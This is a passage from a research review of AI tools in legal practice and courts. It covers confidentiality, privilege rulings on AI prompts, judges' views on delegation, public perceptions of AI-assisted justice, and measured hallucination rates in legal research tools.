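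Lawyers need control over wording because small changes can alter a legal obligation. "Will" and "shall" can have different effects in a contract, so a tool that rewords a clause without showing the change may alter the deal. One of the Harvard participants used AI for grammar and tone but not for legal substance. Another disliked Microsoft's Copilot for "butting in" and wanted suggestions only on request. Most lawyers probably need a tool that proposes edits one at a time and marks every change, as they already do when they revise each other's contracts.

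Finally, checking a tool's output has to take less time than doing the work by hand. One participant said they still had to skim the whole original because the tool might hallucinate. Others tested tools on questions whose answers they already knew. Some of their proposals would make checking faster, such as a contract viewer that shows the meaning of a defined term in place, so the reader doesn't have to scroll back to the definitions. How long checking takes depends on the task. Cheong and colleagues contrast checking the citations in a motion, which might take two hours, with checking whether AI has flagged the right events in 200 hours of video.

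### Client secrets in a chatbot

Confidentiality was the main concern of every public defender Cheong and colleagues interviewed, and a top concern in the Harvard interviews. When a lawyer pastes a client's letter into an ordinary chatbot, the text goes to the provider's servers, where the model runs. The provider may keep the conversation, and its terms may allow it to train later models on the text or share it with others. Besides exposing documents, a leak could reveal how a company negotiates, as one of Swoopes and colleagues' participants feared.

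Lawyers can reduce the risk of exposing confidential information in several ways. One participant removes personal details before using ChatGPT, though an unusual set of facts can identify a client without a name. One Munich provider anonymised documents on the customer's own computers before sending them to an outside model. Business contracts can also restrict what the provider does with the text. Nine of the 15 providers used ChatGPT through Microsoft, which promised that neither OpenAI nor other customers could see the data. But a product sold as private may still send text to another company's model, so the buyer has to know every company that handles the text. A contract with the provider doesn't help when the evidence itself comes with restrictions. Some prosecutors hand over sensitive evidence only if the defence agrees not to put it into any AI system, which rules out even AI transcription.

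### Can an opponent demand the prompts?

Lawyers also worry that a court will order them or their clients to hand over their conversations with a chatbot. American law has two relevant protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, but sharing them with an outsider usually ends the privilege. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and sharing that material usually ends the protection only if the opponent is then likely to get it.

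In *Assini v. Hayward*, decided on 4 June 2026, the plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for every prompt, upload and output that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to prepare his court papers. Justice Rhonda Fischer of the trial court in Nassau County, New York, cancelled the subpoenas and held that drafting with AI can count as protected preparation for litigation, according to the National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the conversations were neither privileged nor confidential, but the court found a reasonable expectation of some confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

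A day earlier, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court had reached a similar result in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. After reading the plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations in private, he held that they were work product and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer gives up this protection by using ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The conversations stayed private, but the plaintiff had to disclose which of the documents exchanged in the lawsuit it had given to the chatbot, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026).

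Federal judges had already disagreed about whether AI conversations are protected. On 10 February 2026, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI conversations of a plaintiff without a lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports the court's reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal anything to an opponent. A magistrate judge in Colorado reached a similar conclusion in March, according to the New York City Bar Association.

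On the same day as the Michigan ruling, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled against Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner knew he was under investigation and had used Anthropic's Claude, without a suggestion from his lawyers, to write reports on his possible defence. He later shared the reports with his lawyers, and FBI agents seized about 31 of them when they arrested him.

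Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's conversations with Claude. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude at his lawyers' direction, so he couldn't claim he was using it to get legal advice from them. Rakoff thought the third point was closer, because if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant working for a lawyer can. The documents were not work product either, because no lawyer had prepared them or asked for them.

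Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the facts. The protected litigants in Michigan and New York had no lawyers, so a rule that protected only lawyers' work would not have helped them. The federal rule for civil lawsuits also covers documents that a party prepares for itself, but Heppner's case was criminal. The judges also disagree about the law, since Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier civil decision that had applied work-product protection without a lawyer's involvement. These are all trial court decisions, which other courts don't have to follow. In July 2026, New England Biz Law Update's *Are AI prompts privileged* (2026) still described the courts' conclusions as conflicting.

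None of these 2026 cases involved a lawyer's own prompts, which are probably safer. Dechert notes that in 2025 a federal court in California treated prompts and AI settings as attorney work product. DLA Piper (2026) reads Heppner narrowly, as a ruling about a non-lawyer who used a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. However, Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that business versions may have similar disclosure terms. Rakoff also wrote in a footnote that if Heppner typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he gave up the privilege covering it. A client who pastes a lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot for a plain-English explanation could therefore lose protection for the memo.

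The recent victories also help only people preparing for litigation. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to negotiate a merger usually can't claim work-product protection, because no lawsuit is expected, and has to rely on privilege. A lawyer's duty to keep clients' secrets is broader than both protections, and defeating a subpoena doesn't help a client whose information has already leaked.

### Needs that conflict

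Lawyers want short output that leaves out nothing important. In the homeowner's case, an AI summary might describe the surveyor's 2020 letter as "a routine inspection report" and leave out the slight movement in one wall. The lawyer would then miss the sentence that could defeat the claim, and nothing in the summary would reveal the omission. Grey text keeps the sentence on the page, but a hurried reader may still skip it. One Harvard participant sensibly suggested reading the marked-up original and then having a different tool write a summary for colleagues. The lawyer would still have the full text, but this would save less time than relying on a summary alone.

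Public defenders face a harder version of the same problem, because they often can't review all their evidence even without AI. Software that finds 80% of the important moments in a video may be a great help to a lawyer who would otherwise have watched a tenth of it, but dangerous for one who would have watched it all. An office can estimate how much the software misses by checking a random sample, as in technology-assisted review. Suppose a defender watches 20 randomly chosen hours out of 200 and finds ten important moments, nine of which the software had flagged. The best estimate is that the software finds 90% of important moments, but with so few in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 55%. The software may also have missed a moment in the other 180 hours that would win the case.

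The Slovak respondents want to use results without checking them, but this conflicts with their wish for trustworthy information and with lawyers' professional duty to check what they submit. Better links make checking faster, but lawyers still have to do it.

Current products have made the most progress on fitting into existing software. One of the Harvard participants named three assistants, DraftWise, Spellbook and Luminance, that work inside Word and show a firm's own precedents beside the document. The same participant complained that many products are sold only to large organisations or don't support Google Docs. But another participant thought always-on assistants inside a document were riskier than tools the user opens deliberately, because they can change the course of the work without the user noticing.

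Lawyers need to keep case information confidential, but a tool gives better answers when it has more of that information. One public defender wanted a "closed universe" so they could give the tool as much information as possible. Cheong and colleagues recommend open models, which an office can download and run on its own machines without sending evidence elsewhere. They say that recent ones, such as Google's Gemma 4, run on common laptops and that defenders' tasks don't need the most advanced models. This is plausible for transcription and sorting documents, but they did not test it on defenders' evidence. An office would avoid subscription fees, but it would need to buy equipment and hire someone to maintain the system, which is difficult for offices that already have too few lawyers.

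## What do judges and court staff need, and what do they want to keep for themselves?

Judges share many of the needs that lawyers describe. They have too much to read, they need the law of their own court, and a false citation can ruin their work. But judges also make decisions that bind people who disagree with them, and they are much less willing to share that part of the job with software.

### Twelve British judges

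*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three hour-long focus groups with 12 serving UK judges. Five sat in the Supreme Court, which hears final appeals, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court, where most ordinary civil claims begin. The first group described a judge's working day, and the researchers turned the answers into a list that the later groups could correct. The list has ten kinds of work: preparing for hearings, running them, deliberating, writing judgments, rewriting them for other audiences, sentencing, administration, training, public speaking and meetings. The judges saw a use for AI in nearly all of them.

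The judges all agreed that a case sometimes comes with more documents than anyone can read. One wanted software that would briefly summarize the documents and suggest an answer, and expected this to save a tenth of their time. Other suggested uses were proofreading, drafting jury instructions, estimating a fair settlement for an injury, and rewriting a judgment so that a child in the case could understand it. Some judges also wanted to search court data for signs that the system treats people unequally.

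One judge would let AI decide requests for more time because a mistake there can be undone. Many of the other answers also fit the distinction between mistakes that can be undone, such as a bad summary for the public, and those that can't, such as a wrong decision that leaves a child in care for two years.

The judges disagreed about sentencing. Some thought AI could review the guidelines and precedents and recommend a sentence. One called human involvement in most minor cases harmful, because it lets each judge's preferences affect the result. Another struggled to see any role for AI in a decision to send someone to prison.

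### Where the line falls

The judges most wanted to keep the evaluative part of a decision for themselves. One said that law is a matter of practical reasoning, and that a judge has to notice when a logical argument is leading to an inhumane result. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by Solovey and colleagues on the same discussions, adds a participant's remark that a judge thinks a result through while writing the judgment, whereas AI works "on a sort of predictive basis". If that is right, a judge who has AI write the judgment gives up part of the decision-making.

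Supreme Court judges therefore write their own reasons. Their assistants research the law and draw up chronologies, but the judges still read the original cases and documents. The judges also value arguing with one another. The court usually sits in panels of five, and one judge doubted that AI, with its single line of reasoning, could improve on the decision in a case that had split the court three to two. This objection seems weaker than the others. A court could consult several models, or ask one model for the best argument on each side, although models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes.

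Trial judges mainly want to keep fact-finding for themselves. If the homeowner with the cracked walls says she never read the surveyor's letter, and the engineer says she rang him about it, a judge has to decide whom to believe. One judge who mostly handles such cases put this "very much on the human side of the boundary". On appeal, the facts are usually settled, and one judge found setting them out again "extremely tedious". Another estimated that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes and the parties' arguments, and would gladly leave all of that to AI.

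Solovey and colleagues think AI first drafts, by contrast, make more sense in busy lower courts, where judges have less time to write. So a tool that sets out the facts would suit a Supreme Court judge but could do harm in the County Court. A tool that drafts reasons would probably find more users there than in the Supreme Court.

What people would leave to AI also depends on the stakes. One participant could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not for taking someone's children into care. In the speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Supreme Court justice Briggs (2026) guesses that the public may likewise let a robot decide a dispute about a kettle sold on eBay, but will want a judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children. A participant in the focus groups expected attitudes to change once people had lived with AI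 decisions elsewhere for 15 years.

Some of the judges' objections would disappear if the software improved. Several had asked chatbots about cases they knew well and got plausible but wrong answers. One answer contained invented citations and stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Others complained that the tools leaned towards American law or summarised badly. All of these tools dated from early 2025 or before. Better ones might persuade the judges to use AI for research, but they wouldn't satisfy a judge who thinks that a person should decide whether a child goes into care.

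The judges also worried about their own skills. Judges browsing the papers sometimes find a document that doesn't fit, which they may never see if AI picks out the relevant pages. Junior judges who generate model answers may not learn to criticise them. Recruitment is also a problem. One participant said, "If the job becomes horrible to do, no one will do it," and High Court judges usually take a large pay cut to accept the role, partly because the work is interesting.

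Nearly half of the Supreme Court took part in this study, but only one County Court judge did, so it is a better guide to the top of the system than to the courts that handle most cases. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and no one else checked the sorting. The published quotations don't identify the speaker's court, to protect confidentiality, so readers can't tell how much judges at the same level agreed.

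### What surveys of judges add

The best numbers come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 federal judges. Random selection makes this sample better than any in the studies of lawyers, but only 112 judges answered, so volunteers may have skewed these results too.

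More than 60% of the judges had used an AI tool at work, but only 22% used one at least weekly. Westlaw's AI research features were the most popular, used by 38%, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. 30% of the judges reported using AI for legal research and 16% for reviewing documents. Only two of 110 used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. Two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform their decisions.

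Fifteen judges who had reported using a tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work", perhaps because they used it too seldom to count or didn't think of a Westlaw search as AI. The true share of users among those who answered is therefore between a half and 62%. Bankruptcy judges, who see many similar cases, seemed to use AI more than judges in the district courts, where most federal trials take place. Ten of 31 bankruptcy judges used it at least weekly, compared with six of 43 district judges, but these groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

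A third of the judges permit AI in their chambers (the judge's own office and staff), a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Their comments differ less than their policies. One judge who encourages AI forbids staff to generate orders or opinions with it, while one who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Like the British judges, most of those who commented accepted some use of AI for research and resisted using it for drafting.

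Several judges admitted that they may not know everything that happens in their chambers. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited were fake. Nearly half of the judges said the court administration had not offered them AI training, and about three-quarters of those who had been offered it attended. One judge wanted a tool for the judiciary that shares no information and "NEVER makes up cases".

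Studies in other countries find a similar division. Solovey and colleagues report that Andreia Martinho's representative survey of Portuguese judges, published in 2024, found them wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. The Judicial Attitude Survey for England and Wales, which 94% of salaried judges answered, found them open to help from LLMs but cautious, and concerned about manipulation, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Kieslich and colleagues cite a study in which German judges welcomed the automation of routine orders and were more critical of risk scores.

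Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes interviews by Dhungel and Heine with 20 German judges, who objected to opaque software. These judges have a legal duty to give reasons, which the losing party can attack on appeal. If nobody can explain how the software reached its result, the judge can't perform that duty by repeating the result. Some British participants hoped that AI would reduce bias, but when researchers asked 131 American judges about risk scores in 2023, 64% did not believe that AI held promise for removing bias.

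### What courts already do with AI

Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official accounts since April 2025. That September, tax tribunal judge McNall became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a published decision that they had used it. McNall used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluation personally, Sargeant reports.

In an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, gave four examples of the courts' current work with AI. The courts are developing a tool to transcribe hearings. Judges use AI to help anonymise judgments, and it sometimes spots details that are harmless separately but could identify someone together, such as a small village, a rare illness and a parent's job. Birss also uses a secure version of Copilot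 to find contradictions in finished judgments. Senior judges use AI to help search their emails and files.

The check for contradictions fits well with what the focus groups wanted to protect, because the judge finds the facts, reaches a decision and writes the reasons before running it. Birss does not always agree with the suggestions but has clarified wording because of them. The check can't show that a decision is right, since a consistent judgment may still rely on a witness who lied.

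Birss knew of no judge who used AI to write a whole judgment, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. In October 2026 the judiciary adopted a position statement that AI may support court work but not replace judicial decisions (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*). Birss, who was by then about to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, described a "cautious but positive" approach (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

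The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, will soon test more ambitious tools. In June 2026 the government announced AI assistants for its judges. Scottish Legal News reports that the assistants will analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial. They are meant to reduce record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026).

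There is less evidence about what court staff need. His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts in England and Wales, wants to take routine tasks off its staff. HMCTS (2026) is exploring transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. Sargeant counted seven tools at the service, two of them in live use, and found an evaluation of only one. In that evaluation, a 2020 report on technology-assisted review, 85% of the practitioners who responded said the technology had not saved costs. Solovey and colleagues spoke only to judges, and Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about their clerks instead of asking the clerks. Neither study could have shown, for example, whether an official who schedules hearings cares more about avoiding double bookings than about summaries.

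Judges in Shenzhen, in China's largely code-based legal system, have delegated the most to AI. Their courts were the first in the world to use LLMs routinely to draft judicial reasoning, and do so in almost all types of civil case, according to a 2024 field study by Liu and Li that Sargeant summarises. The judge makes an initial decision, the LLM drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Judges found the tool most useful for moderately complex cases, because they already had good templates for simple ones and the AI wasn't good enough for the hardest.

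This arrangement leaves the decision to the judge but has an LLM do the writing, which British Supreme Court judges regard as part of deciding. Liu and Li identify a risk that supports this view. An LLM that starts from the judge's conclusion may pick out whatever supports it, and a judge who doesn't struggle to write the reasons loses a chance to discover that the conclusion was wrong. Sargeant doubts that British courts will copy the system.

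### Why the judge should be human

Judges and scholars give several reasons for leaving decisions to humans, and better AI would weaken only some of them. One is the effect of a hearing on the people in it, which focus group participants described in terms of dignity and catharsis. Someone who loses after a judge has listened can say that the hearing was fair and move on. The losing party also needs an explanation they can understand, even if they don't agree with it. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech given as Master of the Rolls, adds that machines decide quickly but people need time to understand and accept a decision.

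This argument could lose its force if litigants came to feel properly heard by software, because catharsis would no longer require a judge. Another participant, a judge, gave a reason that doesn't depend on litigants' feelings. The judge said that society might, as a matter of principle, want a person to decide whether to take children from their family, even if AI would do it better. Vos makes the related point that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is the last place where that person can challenge the government. Vos thinks citizens should give up a human judge in such cases only with fully informed consent, and after Parliament has debated and changed the law.

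A third argument is that human judges decide better because they can recognise an unjust result and show mercy. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested something close to this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The study varied whether the case file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant to the appeal but influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless.

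Whether this sympathy counts for or against the judges depends on the case. A judge passing sentence often has to consider a defendant's hardships, and software that ignored them would make a mistake. In an appeal about a point of law, the same sympathy may lead to different results for two defendants in the same legal position. The experiment is small and used a single case, but it is evidence against the assumption that human feeling only ever corrects the law's mistakes.

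### The cost of waiting for a judge

Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims. People without lawyers can now use a chatbot to draft a claim in seconds, and Birss says they often present their cases more clearly than he would once have expected. But a judge takes far longer to read a claim than a chatbot takes to write it. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The pandemic ended the surplus, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will replace the money while the criminal courts have such a severe backlog.

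Tools that summarise documents or check spelling will speed judges up, but Briggs thinks they won't come close to meeting the demand. Courts would then have to choose between long delays and letting machines decide some cases. One focus group participant said England and Wales already have about one and a half million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. For many of the people involved, the realistic alternative to a machine's decision is no decision. The argument that a human hearing respects people's dignity is weak here, because many of them wouldn't get a hearing.

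Vos thinks economics makes machine decisions in routine cases inevitable. He expects courts to use them at first only if both sides agree, and agreement to become automatic soon after because the machine is so much faster and cheaper. He cites a French report recommending that courts consider algorithms for calculating injury compensation. In February he had said that human judges must remain central to final decisions affecting people's lives, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). Together these views suggest a system in which a machine decides first and a person can appeal to a judge.

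A tenant who needs a deposit back will choose a machine that can decide tomorrow over a judge who can't hear the case for two years, whatever they think of the machine. Their consent is therefore little evidence that the machine is fair. A right of appeal helps only if the tenant can use it cheaply and the judge on appeal looks at the case afresh.

A middle course is for AI to draft decisions and a judge to approve them. Briggs asks whether a litigant would really have a human judge if the judge only reviewed an AI-written plan and draft, and whether judges who did nothing else would keep their skills. Brazil already faces similar pressure, with a backlog of about 80 million cases and judges who issue an average of nine decisions each working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each decision, even without hearings or meetings.

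### Do people think AI-assisted justice is fair?

Many people in Britain object even to modest help from AI in tribunals. Sargeant describes two experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues, published in 2025, with 1,186 and 1,242 participants chosen to resemble the British population. Participants read about an appeal in a tribunal that mostly hears disputes over welfare benefits, handled either by the usual process or by one that used AI. In the first experiment, the AI summarised the case documents for the judge. Of those who read about this process, 22% agreed that it ensured fairness, compared with 58% of those who read about the usual one. In the second, the AI recorded and summarised the hearing, and the figures were 15% with AI and 23% without.

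The usual process should have scored about the same in both experiments, so they probably counted different answers. For example, one may have counted everyone who agreed and the other only those who strongly agreed. The gap within each experiment is still informative. Many participants saw AI as a shortcut unworthy of a judge, and some suspected the government would use it to manipulate results.

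Judges see summaries very differently. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, Vos called them perhaps the greatest labour-saving device. McNall used Copilot to produce them. A judge who discloses such help may therefore lose some public trust, but one who conceals it risks losing much more if it comes out. Briggs wants complete transparency. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use.

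Other results are less negative. In a nationally representative survey of 2,246 Kenyans, Flanagan and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk's analysis and those informed by an AI clerk's. The 1,800 people in an American survey preferred judges who used no AI and gave the lowest ratings to judges who relied on it entirely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2024 study in which American racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, though people in general still preferred human judges.

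People's views of AI in court may depend on what they think of their existing courts. In a 2024 experiment that supports this, Ludwig and colleagues told 298 members of the German public and 267 judges at Bavarian regional courts about unequal sentences for similar crimes. The public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing, but the judges, who already knew about the inequality and were more sceptical from the start, did not. Different views of their courts could also explain why British and Kenyan participants reacted so differently, although this may be due to the wording of the questions, since the Kenyans were asked about legal analysis and the British about summaries.

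The survey participants were all judging an imaginary case. Sargeant found no study of anyone in Britain whose own legal problem had gone through an AI-assisted process. Someone who has waited a year for a decision on their benefits may mind an AI summary less than a survey participant does, or may mind it more because the outcome matters to them.

One of the British judges suggested giving AI help to half of all judges at random and counting how many of their decisions went to appeal. Others objected that this would take 500 years to produce enough data. Appeals are rare, but every case has a losing party, so a court could learn much sooner whether the people who lost thought the judge had listened to them.

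## How do AI legal tools go wrong, and how often?

Lawyers and judges in very different jobs complained about the same mistakes: cases that don't exist, real cases that don't support the point, and answers based on another jurisdiction's law. A system hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that its cited source doesn't support. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents before the LLM writes, prevents many invented cases, but it can still fail at any step between the question and the citation.

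### One question, step by step

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a civil case in an American federal court and wants to appeal. The deadline is normally 30 days after the judgment, but 60 days if the United States or a federal agency is a party. Suppose a woman sues the Department of Veterans Affairs, loses, and comes to a new lawyer 40 days after the judgment. She still has 20 days to appeal. A lawyer who relied on the 30-day rule might tell her to give up, or ask the court for an extension she doesn't need.

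AI legal tools can go wrong when a lawyer's question contains a false premise or leaves out an important fact. For example, a lawyer might ask, "My client missed the 30-day deadline to appeal a federal civil judgment. What can she do?" The question doesn't identify the defendant and assumes the wrong deadline. A colleague would probably ask whom she had sued, but an LLM may accept the premise and explain how to get an extension. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four LLMs with false premises, such as by asking in which year the Supreme Court overruled a case it has never overruled. The models often supplied a year. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, cited in Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), LLMs filled in missing information without saying so 41% of the time and went on to answer.

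Next, the system searches its collection. It has usually split the documents into short passages, and it looks for those closest to the question in wording or meaning. The lawyer's question mentions 30 days, so the passage with the 30-day rule matches well. The 60-day rule is in the next subparagraph, and if the system stored that subparagraph as a separate passage, the search may not return it. The search may also return a state's rules on appeals, which don't apply in federal court. If the search misses the controlling rule, the LLM can get the answer right only from what it learned in training.

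The software then ranks the passages, because it can give the LLM only some of them. A passage can closely match the question but have no legal force. For example, a dissent, in which a judge explains why they disagree with the court's decision, covers the same issue in the same vocabulary as the decision. So does a judgment that a later court has overruled. Commercial databases track whether a case is still good law, but CourtListener, a large free database of American judgments, does not (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). A system built on free data may therefore have no way to rank an overruled case lower.

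Even when it has the right passages, the LLM can leave out a condition, misread an exception or mistake one side's argument for the court's decision. For example, it can turn "Ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" into "your client's appeal was due in 30 days".

Finally, the system attaches a citation. In this example it would cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, so a lawyer who opens the link will find the number they expected.

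Citations can also contain more obvious errors, and Liu and colleagues identified five kinds from real court filings. The case may not exist, the name and reference may belong to different cases, the page number may be wrong, the quotation may not appear in the judgment, or the case may not support the statement. In one filing, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania judgment for a defamation rule that the judgment doesn't contain.

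### What the answer leaves out

Williams divides errors in AI-assisted drafting into two groups. Errors of commission, such as a fabricated case or a misquoted judgment, appear in the text. Errors of omission are missing authorities or facts, which a reader can't spot from the draft alone.

An invented case is the easiest error to find, because the lawyer only has to look up the reference. A real case that doesn't support the point takes longer, because the lawyer has to read it. But checking the citation to the 30-day rule would not reveal that a 60-day rule exists. A lawyer may notice such an omission from experience, or by asking a second tool and comparing the answers, so Williams's conclusion that a lawyer can find one only by redoing the work is a little too strong. But all of these methods rely on information from outside the answer, and lawyers working in an unfamiliar field have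 the least of it.

Omissions are easier to find when the whole source is available, as with a deposition summary, than in legal research, where the missing authority could be anywhere in the law. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, a 2026 paper on summaries of pre-trial testimony, treats hallucinations as unavoidable and focuses on showing readers what a summary leaves out or can't support, which is possible because the transcript is finite.

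Omissions are also harder to count. A researcher can find false statements by checking each statement in an answer, but can find omissions only by knowing what a complete answer contains. Studies that count only false statements therefore don't fully measure how often a tool fails lawyers.

### Does the authority support the claim?

The answer about the 30-day deadline would pass many common checks because its source exists, is relevant and contains the number. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a stricter test called legal warrant. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the jurisdiction and the facts, is current on the relevant date and has the legal force the answer gives it. The 30-day rule fails because it doesn't apply to a case against a federal agency. An answer that presents a dissent as the court's decision fails on legal force.

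The test applies to every consequential claim in an answer, which in a tool for lawyers means any statement that would need an authority in a memo or a letter of advice. Claims don't have to be settled law. A lawyer may argue that a court should extend an existing rule, and an answer can suggest such an argument if it labels it as one and discloses contrary authority.

Taranukhin and Shwartz separately judge whether the system chose the right type of response. It can answer, narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, give a warning, correct a false premise or decline. In the example, a good response would state that the deadline is 60 days if a federal agency was a party, and ask who the defendant was. A blanket refusal would contain no false claims, but it would withhold the rule needed to appeal on time.

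The researchers tried the method on six questions designed to be difficult, and wrote three answers to each themselves. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and its authority. The trial shows that reviewers can judge whether a citation is genuine separately from whether it supports the claim, but it can't show how often real systems fail. Testing real systems would be expensive because lawyers would have to confirm the important judgments, and they sometimes disagree about what a case supports.

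Checking an answer claim by claim also makes it difficult to catch an issue missing from the answer. For example, a timely motion for a new trial usually postpones the deadline for an appeal. An answer that leaves out such motions contains no claim about them to check. An answer key that lists everything a good answer needs would catch this omission, but someone has to write the key for each question.

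### The early measurements

Dahl and colleagues published the first large study of legal hallucinations. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and asked four general-purpose models, including GPT-4, more than 800,000 questions. The models answered from memory. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided a case. Others required more understanding, such as whether two cases agreed with each other.

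On questions with a known answer, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The paper gives the upper figure as 88%, although Williams gives it as 82%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. When asked whether two cases agreed, they did little better than chance. They were also overconfident in their answers.

These rates probably overstate the errors lawyers would have encountered even at the time, because the researchers chose cases at random within each court and period, and lawyers look up well-known cases more often. On some of the harder questions, however, the study understates the problem. The researchers had no answer key for these, so they asked each question twice and counted a hallucination only if the two answers contradicted each other, which missed any mistake the model repeated.

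The same generation of models did much better at other legal work. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, gave five models and a lawyer with a year's experience the same tasks, based on a customer who found an insect in her drink. Fifty law students rated the results without knowing that one set came from a person. They rated every model above the lawyer at summarising the case, but the models frequently hallucinated when doing specialised legal research.

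*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study led by Varun Magesh, tested commercial research tools that use RAG. Some sellers had marketed their tools as free of hallucinations. The preregistered study found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). That rate is much lower than Dahl and colleagues found, which suggests that retrieval helps, but the two studies used different questions, so the difference doesn't show how much.

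### Research agents in 2026

Newer systems can search, read what they find and search again. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models released between February and June 2026 did this on 413 questions about American law. The models could search the web and CourtListener, open pages and store documents for later. Fifteen practising lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time.

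For each question, the lawyers also listed what a correct answer must contain, about nine items on average. An answer passed only if it had every item and all its citations checked out. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 40.0%. The weakest model passed on 12.6%. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%.

Partial credit makes these models look much more reliable than they are. A model that got each of nine items right 85% of the time, independently, would get all nine right only about 23% of the time (0.85 to the power of 9). Opus 4.8 gets every item right more often than that because its misses tend to fall on the same questions. A lawyer still can't tell from the answer alone whether it is complete.

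On average, the models missed at least one of the most important items, such as the central conclusion, on 29.5% of the questions. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer had everything it needed but contained a bad citation. Missing or wrong content therefore caused many more failures than citation errors alone.

The models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities, with an average pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest. They did about as well as usual on questions that depended on whether a rule was still in force. Pass rates varied even more by area of law, averaging 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law. A lawyer who has had good results from a tool in one field therefore can't assume that it will work as well in another.

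Spending more money or making more tool calls didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question, while Opus 4.8 cost $2.97 and did slightly better. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 tool calls per question but passed only 15.5% of questions. The stronger systems read and verified sources instead of repeating searches.

Models did much better with retrieval. Without tools, Opus 4.8 gave passing answers to only 8.7% of the questions, and every model without tools did worse than the weakest model with them. This is the clearest evidence that lawyers should not do legal research in a chatbot that isn't searching for sources.

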